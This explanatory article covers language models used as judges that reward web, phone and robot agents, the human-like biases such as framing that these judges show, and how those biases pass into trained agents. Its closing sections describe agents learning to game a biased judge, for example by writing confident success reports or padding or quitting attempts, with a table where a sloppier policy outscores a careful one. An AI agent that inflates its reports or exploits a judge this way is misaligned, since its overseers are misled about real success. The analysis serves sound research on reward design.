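# Human-like judgment biases in language models and the agents trained on their scores

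## How does a language model reward an agent?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text. A vision-language model also takes in images or video. Developers use both kinds as judges to grade other AI systems, including agents such as a program that operates a web browser or the controller of a robot arm. The judge receives a record of what the agent did and outputs a verdict, and developers then train the agent on such verdicts. Psychologists have found that people's judgments shift with many things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or a number they happened to see beforehand. Language models show some of the same biases. If a judge shows these biases when it grades an agent, training can pass them on to the agent's behavior.

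The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, observes the new state, and repeats this until the attempt ends. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network. The record of one attempt, with states and actions in order, is a trajectory. During the attempt or at its end, the agent receives numbers called rewards. Their sum is the return, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function, which determines these rewards, the main factor in an agent's performance and notoriously hard to design.

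Reinforcement learning had many of its biggest successes on tasks where a reward was readily available. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) lists examples such as the win or loss of a game, a change in the score, and the forward motion of a simulated body. Most useful tasks have no such reward. Even in a simulated world, where a program can read every variable, it is hard to write code that decides whether an agent has built a house. For real robots, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing options. People can label every attempt, or they can write reward functions by hand, which are brittle and take long trial and error to tune.

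On computers and phones, a developer can sometimes check the final state of the system, for instance whether a file exists or a setting has changed. But Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that each task needs its own check, and the work does not scale to new apps. Checking is even harder on the live web, because pages change from day to day and open-ended tasks often have no reliable rule for success.

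A web agent might be told to buy the cheapest phone case in an online shop. A hand-written check would need the shop's full price list at the time of purchase, a definition of "phone case" and access to the order, while a judge needs the instruction and the trajectory. The agent might search for phone cases, buy one from the first page of results for $6.99 and report that it has finished, even though the second page lists one for $4.99. There are three common ways to turn a judge's text about this attempt into a reward.

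### A yes-or-no verdict

A success detector is a judge that answers whether the agent accomplished the task. Its prompt contains the instruction, some record of the attempt and a question. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed template for the question. For the shopping task, it would read "Did the agent successfully buy the cheapest phone case?" A short program then converts "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0. If the judge answers correctly, the $6.99 purchase gets 0, the same reward as an agent that never found the shop.

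Some developers base the reward on the judge's probabilities instead of its words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, sets the reward to 1 when the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold α, and to 0 otherwise. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 1 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 0.8, so the developer can make the same model stricter or more lenient without changing the prompt.

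In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent on live sites using verdicts of this kind. Their judge receives the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots, and the history of browser commands with the browser's feedback on each. The agent earns a positive reward only if the judge's verdict is success and the agent followed the required output format. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward, and all other outcomes earn zero.

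The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the verdicts on a group of the agent's attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become roughly +1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. If all four attempts get the same verdict, there is no difference to learn from, so Yang and colleagues discard the group.

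### A number on a scale

A judge can also grade how far the agent got. Lee and colleagues use a rubric from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed; a 2 means a small but insufficient change; a 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement or several requirements; a 4 means the result misses a single minor requirement; and a 5 means it satisfies all requirements.

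Under this rubric, buying the $6.99 phone case scores well above an attempt that never found the shop. The agent bought the right kind of thing, but the judge must decide whether "cheapest" is a major requirement, which would make the score a 3, or a minor one, which would make it a 4. Scoring on a scale involves many small decisions like this one, which are hidden or never come up when the judge only answers yes or no.

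Rewards for partial progress can also make learning easier. Lee and colleagues compared reward types in Robomimic, a simulator for robot manipulation. They trained a vision-language model to predict from video either binary success, continuous progress between 0 and 1, or the same progress divided into five levels, and then trained robot policies on each kind of prediction. Policies trained on either form of progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on predicted binary success did significantly worse. The two forms of progress gave similar results, and the team chose five levels because people label them more consistently. The comparison covers three simulated tasks and one training algorithm. It is decent evidence for short manipulation tasks but weak evidence for longer tasks such as online shopping that takes forty clicks.

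### A choice between two trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one, and much of chatbot training relies on such comparisons. For agents, the judge receives two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. For example, attempt A might be the $6.99 purchase, while in attempt B the agent sorts the cases by price, opens the one for $4.99 and runs out of steps before paying. A judge might choose either attempt or declare a tie.

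A choice is not yet a reward, because training needs a number for each trajectory on its own. The usual bridge is a reward model: a separate network r that maps a trajectory, or a single observation from it, to a number. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, followed this route. They showed a model many pairs of observations, recorded which one it considered closer to the goal, and fitted r to the record. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

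P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. It is about 0.73 if A's reward is 1 higher, and about 0.88 if it is 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves it unchanged, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

To fit the model, the developer starts with arbitrary values of r and computes, for each pair in the record, the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice. The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, or, for a tie, the average of the losses for the two possible choices. Gradient descent then adjusts r to lower the total loss. Each choice raises the chosen attempt's reward and lowers the other's in proportion to one minus the probability, so a choice to which the model already gives 0.95 has little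 effect, while one to which it gives 0.2 has a large effect. If the judge, over many queries about the two shopping attempts, picks B three times in four, the best fit for that pair puts r(B) above r(A) by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Once fitted, the reward model can score new trajectories without the judge, but r retains any consistent leaning in the judge's choices.

Comparisons can also be used without this formula. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a robot reward model to predict which of two videos better completes the instruction, using a classifier that sees both videos at once. This comparison is an additional training objective, and the reward comes from a second output that estimates progress frame by frame. They add comparisons so that failed attempts can be used as training data. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt had made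 after three seconds, but easy to rank it below a good one.

### Outcomes and steps

All three formats can apply to a whole attempt or to parts of it. Outcome scoring gives one reward at the end. Step scoring, also called process scoring, gives rewards along the way. In the phone case example, the agent would get some reward for searching in the right category and some for sorting by price, but none for opening the $6.99 case.

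Outcome scoring requires less of the judge but gives the agent little to learn from. The review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes end-of-attempt rewards as sparse and the learning signal from them as potentially weak. A single reward at the end doesn't show which of forty clicks earned it. Yang and colleagues give every turn of a trajectory the same share of the reward, so a pointless detour in a successful purchase is reinforced as much as the decision to sort by price. The detour should lose this advantage as it also appears in failures, but that requires data from many attempts.

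Klissarov and colleagues got rewards for individual steps almost as a by-product, because they drew their pairs of observations from anywhere in a trajectory, not only from its end. In a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the fitted reward rose at the key and again at the door. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. However, a grid world is a toy environment with obvious sub-goals. Scoring each step also requires more judgments, which gives the judge more chances to make mistakes.

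### Early work, 2023 and 2024

These methods have a short history, but the models in the first studies are already several generations old. Baumli and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which a language model supplied a binary reward in negotiation games. In 2023 Du and colleagues treated success detection as visual question answering, an approach they called SuccessVQA. The model receives a short video clip and a question about the task, and answers "yes" or "no". They trained Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on clips labelled by human raters. The clips came from a simulated household, a real robot and first-person videos of people. Flamingo beat detectors built specially for the household and the robot on instructions with new wording and scenes with new camera angles. Unseen videos of people were harder for it. Most of this work tested the detector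 without using it to train an agent.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house and on an Android emulator. They computed the reward with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. An agent received a reward of 1 when the current screen matched the goal's description sufficiently better than it matched descriptions of other goals. As the agents collected more of this reward, their true success also rose, with a steady gap between the two. Phrasing the goal as a description of the finished state, such as "a screenshot of" a given app, worked better than phrasing it as a command to open the app.

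Klissarov and colleagues made the broadest early comparison of ways to get a reward from a model. They tested four methods on the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, a set of web tasks and a robot simulator: a number the model writes directly, a Bradley-Terry fit to its choices between observations, code it writes for a reward function, and a similarity score like Baumli's. Only the choices gave a workable reward in every environment. Directly written numbers did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. The rewards came from Llama 3 and PaliGemma, so the ranking may not hold for the models used as judges in 2026.

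### Judges in training, 2025 and 2026

By 2026, judges had become an ordinary part of training, especially for tasks whose results no rule can check. Yang and colleagues list thirteen training pipelines for web agents, including their own. Six get their reward from a judge, four get it from rules, and three only imitate demonstrations. All three systems that learn on the open web use a judge, while three of the four that learn on simulated or self-hosted websites use rules.

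Using a language model as the judge adds only a modest cost to training. A typical training run by Yang and colleagues needs about 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost roughly $545 in total. They then trained a smaller judge, with eight billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. The web agent trained with the smaller judge had an average success rate of 68.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

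*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) tested its judge for phone tasks before using it as a reward. On 296 trajectories with human labels, the judge was right 90% of the time for English tasks and 89% for Chinese ones. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes ProRe, a 2025 system that goes beyond reading by sending a second agent into the live environment to gather evidence. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares a judge that takes a vote with one that works in three stages, and adopts the three-stage judge.

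Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on scores from their own judge model. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at placing a toy monkey on a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a human gave the rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial model that Google built for robots, they were 10% and 45%. Each figure is based on twenty trials, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the gap between the two models on the monkey task is unlikely to be due to chance.

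Scores can also be used to filter training data. Guo and colleagues run a robot's policy inside a learned video simulator, keep the simulated attempts that their judge accepts, and train the policy to imitate those along with real successes. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a graded version for real robots, in which the judge scores frames from sixty recorded attempts per task. The average of an attempt's three highest scores determines whether it enters the training data several times, in part or not at all. Neither method gives the robot a reward while it acts, but the judge's scores still shape what it learns to do.

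### Judge bias and random error

All of these judges make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested thirty combinations of judging method and model on 931 human-labeled phone trajectories and found accuracies from 76% to 91%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since pairs of human annotators agreed on only 88.4% of cases before discussing them. For training an agent, however, whether the judge's errors follow a pattern matters more than how many there are.

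A judge that gets one shopping trip in ten wrong at random gives successful attempts 0.9 on average and failed ones 0.1. This still rewards the agent for buying the cheapest case, though less strongly than an accurate judge would, and it rewards nothing else. Another judge might accept the same $6.99 purchase 10% of the time when the agent closes with "Done" and 30% of the time when it closes with "I have successfully bought the cheapest phone case". The difference of 0.2 is judge bias, a systematic shift in the score caused by a feature that has no bearing on how good the behaviour was. The score can be written as q + b·x + ε, where q is the judge's average score for the behaviour without the irrelevant feature, x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, b is the bias, and ε is random error that averages to zero. Averaging a hundred independent judgments shrinks the typical size of the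 random error to a tenth but leaves b unchanged, so when b is positive, an agent that can produce the feature at will can still raise its average score by doing so.

A judge's errors can also be systematic without depending on any one feature, as when it tends to approve flawed attempts in general (agreement bias). Accuracy alone does not reveal this bias. On the trajectories that Wang and colleagues used to check their reward judges, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were both right 88.8% of the time, but 93.7% of the attempts that GPT-5.2 accepted had succeeded, compared with 80.2% for the Qwen model. Wang and colleagues also looked at the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, 30 of 48 such errors were rejections of real successes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were approvals of failures, and in 17 cases the judge had accepted a screen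 that only looked right. Testing whether a particular feature is responsible requires keeping the behaviour fixed and changing only that feature, as with the two closing messages above.

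## Which human judgment patterns do language models reproduce?

Psychologists test people for biases by writing two versions of a question that differ only in something irrelevant and comparing the answers. Researchers now give the same questions to language models. Each call to the model stands in for one participant, and because a model's answers vary from call to call, researchers repeat every question many times. The questions concern topics such as epidemics, investments and job candidates, so the results describe how a model answers a questionnaire. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the same model shows the same bias when it judges an agent.

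### The framing problem

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. In the classic test, a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents choose between two programs to combat a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One group reads the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other reads them described as deaths.

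| Wording | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will |
| Die | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will |

Both rows describe the same two programs, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. Program B also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600). A respondent can reasonably prefer the certainty of A or the chance of saving everyone in B, but a change in wording is no reason to switch between them. The test therefore doesn't need a correct answer, which makes it useful for studying judges. Many agent attempts have no agreed score, but two equivalent descriptions of the same attempt should still get the same score.

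People's preferences do shift with the wording. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic experiments for language models, 152 students answered the original "saved" version and 155 answered the "die" version. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated the problem with a scale from 1 (strongly favor A) to 6 (strongly favor B). The average was 2.85 with the "saved" wording and 3.84 with the "die" wording, so the typical answer moved from favoring the safe program to favoring the gamble. The gap was nearly the same in a later wave of the survey. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, who found that the effect is reliable but that its size depends on the design of the task.

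The shift can be very large in language models. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several families gave 1,640 answers to each of two logically equivalent prompts. They chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one prompt and 68.8% of answers to the other. The experiment used one pair of fixed prompts, so the exact gap is weak evidence about other wordings.

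*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions and found a framing effect in all seven, though its size differed a lot between model families. With three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study replaced the fixed templates with conversational paraphrases. The average shift towards risk under the loss wording was 0.363 with both the templates and the paraphrases. The study also generated each answer three times, and changing the frame caused far more disagreement than repeating the same prompt, so the shift is a bias and not random error.

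Framing may not affect every model. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* also describes a 2026 comparison of twenty models by Ge and colleagues, in which the frame affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and the frame did affect it in the advice experiment. The two experiments used different tasks, so a developer can't assume that a reasoning model will be consistent on a new task.

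### Preferences and beliefs

Framing is one of dozens of judgment patterns that psychologists have documented in people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen classic questions, 100 times each, for *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Six questions are about preferences, such as whether the respondent wants a gamble or a sure amount, or money now or later. The other ten are about beliefs concerning what is true or likely, such as how much to trust a small sample.

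Each answer was classified as rational, human-like, or neither. For preferences, the rational answer under expected utility theory is the option with the highest total value when each possible final outcome is weighted by its probability. For beliefs, the rational answer is the one reached by updating on the evidence with Bayes' law. A human-like answer departs from these standards in the way most people do.

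One of the preference questions is a framing problem about money. In the first scenario, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between a coin flip for another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the second, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between a coin flip that may lose $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Both scenarios offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same switch in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios in every run.

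Across the sixteen questions, the four most capable models in the experiment gave mostly rational answers about beliefs but often human-like ones about preferences:

| Model | Preference questions answered mostly like people (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The gap widened in newer and larger models. Newer models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than older models of similar scale, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. Larger models gave rational answers to preference questions 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation, and rational answers to belief questions 24 points more often. They also gave human-like answers to preference questions 22 points more often,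 but that difference was not statistically significant. There were only six preference questions, so one or two can sway the result.

All twelve models were released between 2022 and 2024, so the results describe older models even though the paper is recent. Those models' good record on beliefs also had limits. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a random series and asked them to forecast it. Large models came close to the right answer one step ahead, but five steps ahead they made the same mistake as people and expected the recent level to persist for too long.

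A judge of agents needs both beliefs and preferences. The shopping agent that bought a phone case for $6.99 when page two listed one for $4.99 is an example. The judge has to form beliefs about whether the order went through and whether the agent opened page two. It also needs preferences to decide whether "cheapest" is a major or a minor requirement, and whether a finished purchase at $6.99 is better than an unfinished one at $4.99. A yes-or-no verdict on a clear goal depends mostly on beliefs, while a rubric score or a choice between two attempts depends more on preferences.

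Bini and colleagues didn't test judges, but if the split carries over to judging, switching to a more capable judge would reduce factual errors while leaving human-like biases in place, or even strengthening them. Those biases would also be harder to notice, because developers usually check a judge against human labels. They can catch a misread screen this way, but they may miss a bias that the human labelers share, such as a tendency to weigh one kind of flaw more heavily than another.

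### Larger test batteries

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested thirty biases in twenty models, all from 2024 or earlier. For each bias, they wrote a control and a treatment version of a decision. GPT-4o then filled in details from 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which gave 30,000 pairs. Their score is usually the difference between a model's two answers divided by the larger one, and is positive when the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers do. If the model picks 6 on a seven-point scale in one version and 4 in the other, the score is (6 − 4)/6, or about 0.33. A one-point shift counts for more at the low end of the scale (from 2 to 1 gives 0.5) than at the high end (from 7 to 6 gives 0.14), so the scores only roughly show which biases are larger.

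The average score for framing was 0.41, among the highest of the thirty biases. Most, but not all, of the other biases also ran in the same direction as in people. For example, the models on average preferred change, whereas people tend to prefer leaving things as they are.

Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's overall bias and its size or capability. This seems to conflict with the later results of Bini and colleagues, but the two may be compatible because Malberg and colleagues averaged over all thirty biases. If larger or more capable models are less biased on questions of belief but more biased on questions of preference, the average may hardly change.

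The largest set of tests is in *The Bias is in the Details*, by Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025). They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, varied the details and length of the prompts, and collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Depending on the model and the setting, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses were consistent with a bias, and larger models tended to show less bias. Models differed widely. On framing, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a biased answer about 18% of the time and its smaller relative Phi-3.5-mini about 74%.

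However, these percentages do not measure a shift between two versions of a question. One example asks the respondent to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. A model that picks the second may have been influenced by the positive wording or may have failed to subtract, and a model that chooses at random would count as biased half the time. A mirrored pair, which changes only the wording, distinguishes these cases.

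### Where the patterns come from

A model learns in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them. In pretraining, it learns to predict human text, which includes both people's biased choices and textbooks that describe them. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Developers then often train it on human ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer answers that reflect their biases.

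Early evidence pointed to the later stages of training as the source of these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three biases in older models, including the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure outcome. The biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4. But this comparison can't show whether the tuning data created the biases or only brought out ones the models had already learned in pretraining.

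To separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model and checked which models resembled each other. Models should group by instruction data if that data creates the biases, or by pretrained base if pretraining does.

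The models clustered more by pretrained base than by instruction data. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model resembles its own group more than the other one. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained base, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. For example, ordinary instruction tuning had given OLMo a reversed certainty effect and T5 a normal one, and after the instruction-data swap, most models built on each base still showed that base's effect.

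This fits the earlier finding if pretraining largely sets the direction of a bias and tuning makes it visible. However, a silhouette score of 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the groups overlap a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could explain part of the grouping. That explanation is less likely because the result held for Llama 2 and Mistral models of the same size, which other developers had tuned on shared datasets. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

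If developers tune three judges from one pretrained model, the judges will probably share many of its biases rather than err independently, so a vote among them would reduce random error more than bias. None of these experiments included such a vote.

Bini and colleagues suspect that advanced models answer preference questions like people partly because they were trained on human feedback. Testing this would require comparing versions of one model with and without that training, but the twelve models in their study also differ in many other ways.

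Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation more directly. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two fictional currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one condition, they also told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was also 10, so that both options were worth the same, the reported preference swayed 37.5% of the simulated participants. When the sure amount was only 5, it still swayed 17%.

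In a second experiment, the prompt reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this is no evidence of which currency people like, but the models still copied the supposed preference for Tenits to a similar degree. In a third, the models adopted the attitude to losses of people in a fictitious experiment, and whether that experiment had 43 or 10,583 participants made no significant difference. Even a scientific abstract that described loss aversion as a bias made GPT-4o more loss averse.

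The last result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the model to use only the information provided, which encourages copying. Yechiam and Tarabeih induced these biases through the prompt, so they showed that models readily copy reported behavior. This makes imitation during training more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Their results are more directly relevant to how developers write prompts for judges. A prompt that mentions how people rated similar attempts could pull the judge's verdict towards those ratings, even if they come from a handful of people.

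### Memorized tests, prompts and languages

The 600-lives problem appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognize it and reproduce the famous answer. In that case the test measures memory, and a judge reading a new trajectory might show no such bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests this objection on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The experimenters used the textbook scenario and a newly invented one, each with and without naming the framing effect in the prompt. When the prompt didn't name it, the model nearly always chose the sure option in both frames, so there was almost no effect. The effect appeared when the prompt named it, and it was larger in the new scenario.

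If the model had been recalling the textbook percentages, the textbook scenario should have shown the larger effect. But the model may have learned the general pattern and reproduce it when the prompt mentions framing effects, or it may detect that it is being tested. The experiment had only one scenario of each kind, so its write-up calls the difference suggestive. Still, the near-zero effect without the label suggests that the bias may not appear in model judges, whose prompts don't mention framing effects. However, the advice experiment found the same average shift after paraphrasing, and Malberg and colleagues found framing effects in hundreds of newly written scenarios. Memorized wording can't easily explain either result.

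Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%. The exception was overattribution, the tendency to blame a person's character for what circumstances caused, which grew by up to 8.8%. A judge with this bias might blame the agent when a website fails to load. Older studies disagree on whether models' errors are human-like. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that intuitive reasoning errors appeared as models grew and mostly disappeared in later chat models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that models' errors were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike people's.

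Models' biases also depend on the language of the prompt. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared 1,521 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a task with explicit logical rules but made human-like errors on tasks that invite mental shortcuts, and the pattern varied with both the model and the language. A judge could therefore have different biases in two languages even if it is equally accurate in both, as the phone judge in *Darwin Mobile Agent* nearly was in English and Chinese.

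### Is less bias better?

In the comment article *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the goal of removing these patterns. They argue that many biases are adaptations that work well in some contexts, and that correcting one requires choosing what the right answer is. For example, a self-driving car that never swerves shows a bias towards inaction. Making it swerve whenever this saves more people wouldn't make it neutral, because that is also a moral rule that someone has to choose.

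A bias score is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picks answers at random, and its framing score was 0.01. The smallest Llama model had one of the lowest framing scores among the real models, at 0.10, but it failed to choose any option in a third of all test cases. Similarly, a judge that rejects every attempt has no framing effect but is useless as a source of rewards.

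The argument about moral choices applies to how a judge should weigh a risky shortcut against a slow, safe route. There is no neutral answer, so the developer has to decide and write down the choice. The argument applies less to framing, because two equivalent descriptions of the same attempt should get the same reward whatever the developer values.

Dentella and colleagues might reply that wording often carries information. When a doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate, that choice may reflect how the treatment compares with the alternatives. Similarly, if agents that report success confidently succeed more often, a judge that gives weight to a confident closing message will be more accurate on existing trajectories. But training agents on the judge's scores can break the correlation between confidence and success, and the judge would then lose this advantage.

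## How does a bias in the scores become a habit of the agent?

Training passes a judge's bias on to an agent only if the bias makes some behaviours score higher than others. To see which biases do this, it helps to extend the earlier formula for a judge's score from a single feature to a whole trajectory τ:

S(τ) = R(τ) + B(τ) + ε

R is the true reward, the score that the attempt deserves by the developer's standards. B is the bias, and ε is again the random error. A policy produces many different trajectories, and training increases its average score, which equals its average true reward plus its average bias. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing the task better or by producing more trajectories with a larger B. If B is the same for every trajectory, the agent can raise its score only by doing the task better.

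### Biases that cancel out

If a generous judge adds 0.2 to every score, every policy's average rises by 0.2 and the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, so a judge that squeezes its scores evenly into half of the scale does no harm. But stretching some parts of the scale more than others can change the ranking, because it alters how much a risky attempt is worth compared with a safe one.

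The result for offsets assumes one score per attempt. Outcome scoring adds an offset to the return once, while step scoring adds it at every scored step. This follows from the definitions in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). If every attempt lasts 40 steps, the offset still adds the same total to each one, but most agents can make an attempt longer or shorter.

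Suppose that buying the right phone case is worth 1 and that a judge that scores each step adds 0.02 every time. A ten-step purchase then scores 1.2, while 70 steps of browsing without buying anything score 1.4. If the judge instead subtracts 0.02 at each step, a purchase that needs 60 steps scores −0.2, and an agent that gives up after one step scores −0.02. Slight generosity would be harmless in a single score for the whole attempt, but when it is repeated at every step, it rewards the agent for taking more steps. Slight harshness at every step rewards quitting. Discounting later rewards weakens these effects but doesn't remove them.

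Group-relative scoring removes any offset shared by all attempts at a task, even if the offset differs from task to task. GRPO, the algorithm behind Yang and colleagues' web agent, does this by subtracting the mean score of a group of attempts at the same task. For example, a judge might lower every attempt's score by the same amount when the instruction is in Russian rather than English, but the differences between those attempts would stay the same.

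GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify a bias that varies within the group. Suppose the agent makes four equally good purchases, and the judge gives three of them 0.5 and the fourth 0.6 because of its confident closing message. After normalization, the fourth attempt gets +1.7 and the others −0.6, the same values they would get if the fourth had succeeded and the others had failed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. Without it, the confident message would count for a tenth as much as a real success.

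Whether a human-like bias cancels out therefore depends on whether it comes from text that all attempts share or from text the agent writes. If the judge's prompt asks about failure instead of success, it does so for the whole group, and an equal drop in all the scores has no effect. But an agent that writes its own closing report can choose between "met four of five requirements" and "missed one requirement". If the judge prefers the first wording, training will favour agents that use it. Similarly, a number in the agent's report can differ between attempts, while a number in the task instructions is the same for all of them. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, not from an experiment.

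### Errors in yes-or-no verdicts

A success detector can only output 1 or 0, so a bias shows up as a change in how often it makes each kind of mistake. A real success gets a 1 with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), the share of successes that the judge accepts. A real failure gets a 1 with probability 1 − TNR, where the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of failures that the judge rejects. If truth is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, one line covers both cases:

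E[score | truth] = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) · truth

The second term is zero for a failure, and for a success the two TNR terms cancel and leave TPR. The first term is an offset, which subtracting the group mean removes. The factor in the second term, known as Youden's index J, measures how much signal remains. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and rejects 70% of failures has J = 0.6, so a success scores only 0.6 more than a failure on average, instead of 1. If a judge's agreement bias is so strong that it accepts everything, J = 0 and the agent can learn nothing from its scores.

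In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this means for GRPO. The average gap between good and bad answers after normalization is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Good answers gain probability when J is positive, the policy drifts when J is zero, and training makes the policy worse when J is negative. They predicted that when J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and planted random errors in the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

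Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi review only partly agree. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4. The kind of error also matters. At J = 0.3, a code-writing model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. This is a problem for model judges, because *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes false acceptance as their typical error and false rejection as that of rule-based checkers.

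The formula also assumes that the error rates depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. If they depend on how the agent behaved, training can favour the worse behaviour. Suppose one policy compares prices on both pages of the shop and closes with "Done", while another buys from the first page and closes with a long, confident report:

| | Compares both pages, short message | Buys from page one, confident report |
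|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 60% | 30% |
| Judge accepts successes | 80% | 95% |
| Judge accepts failures | 10% | 40% |
| Average score | 0.52 | 0.565 |

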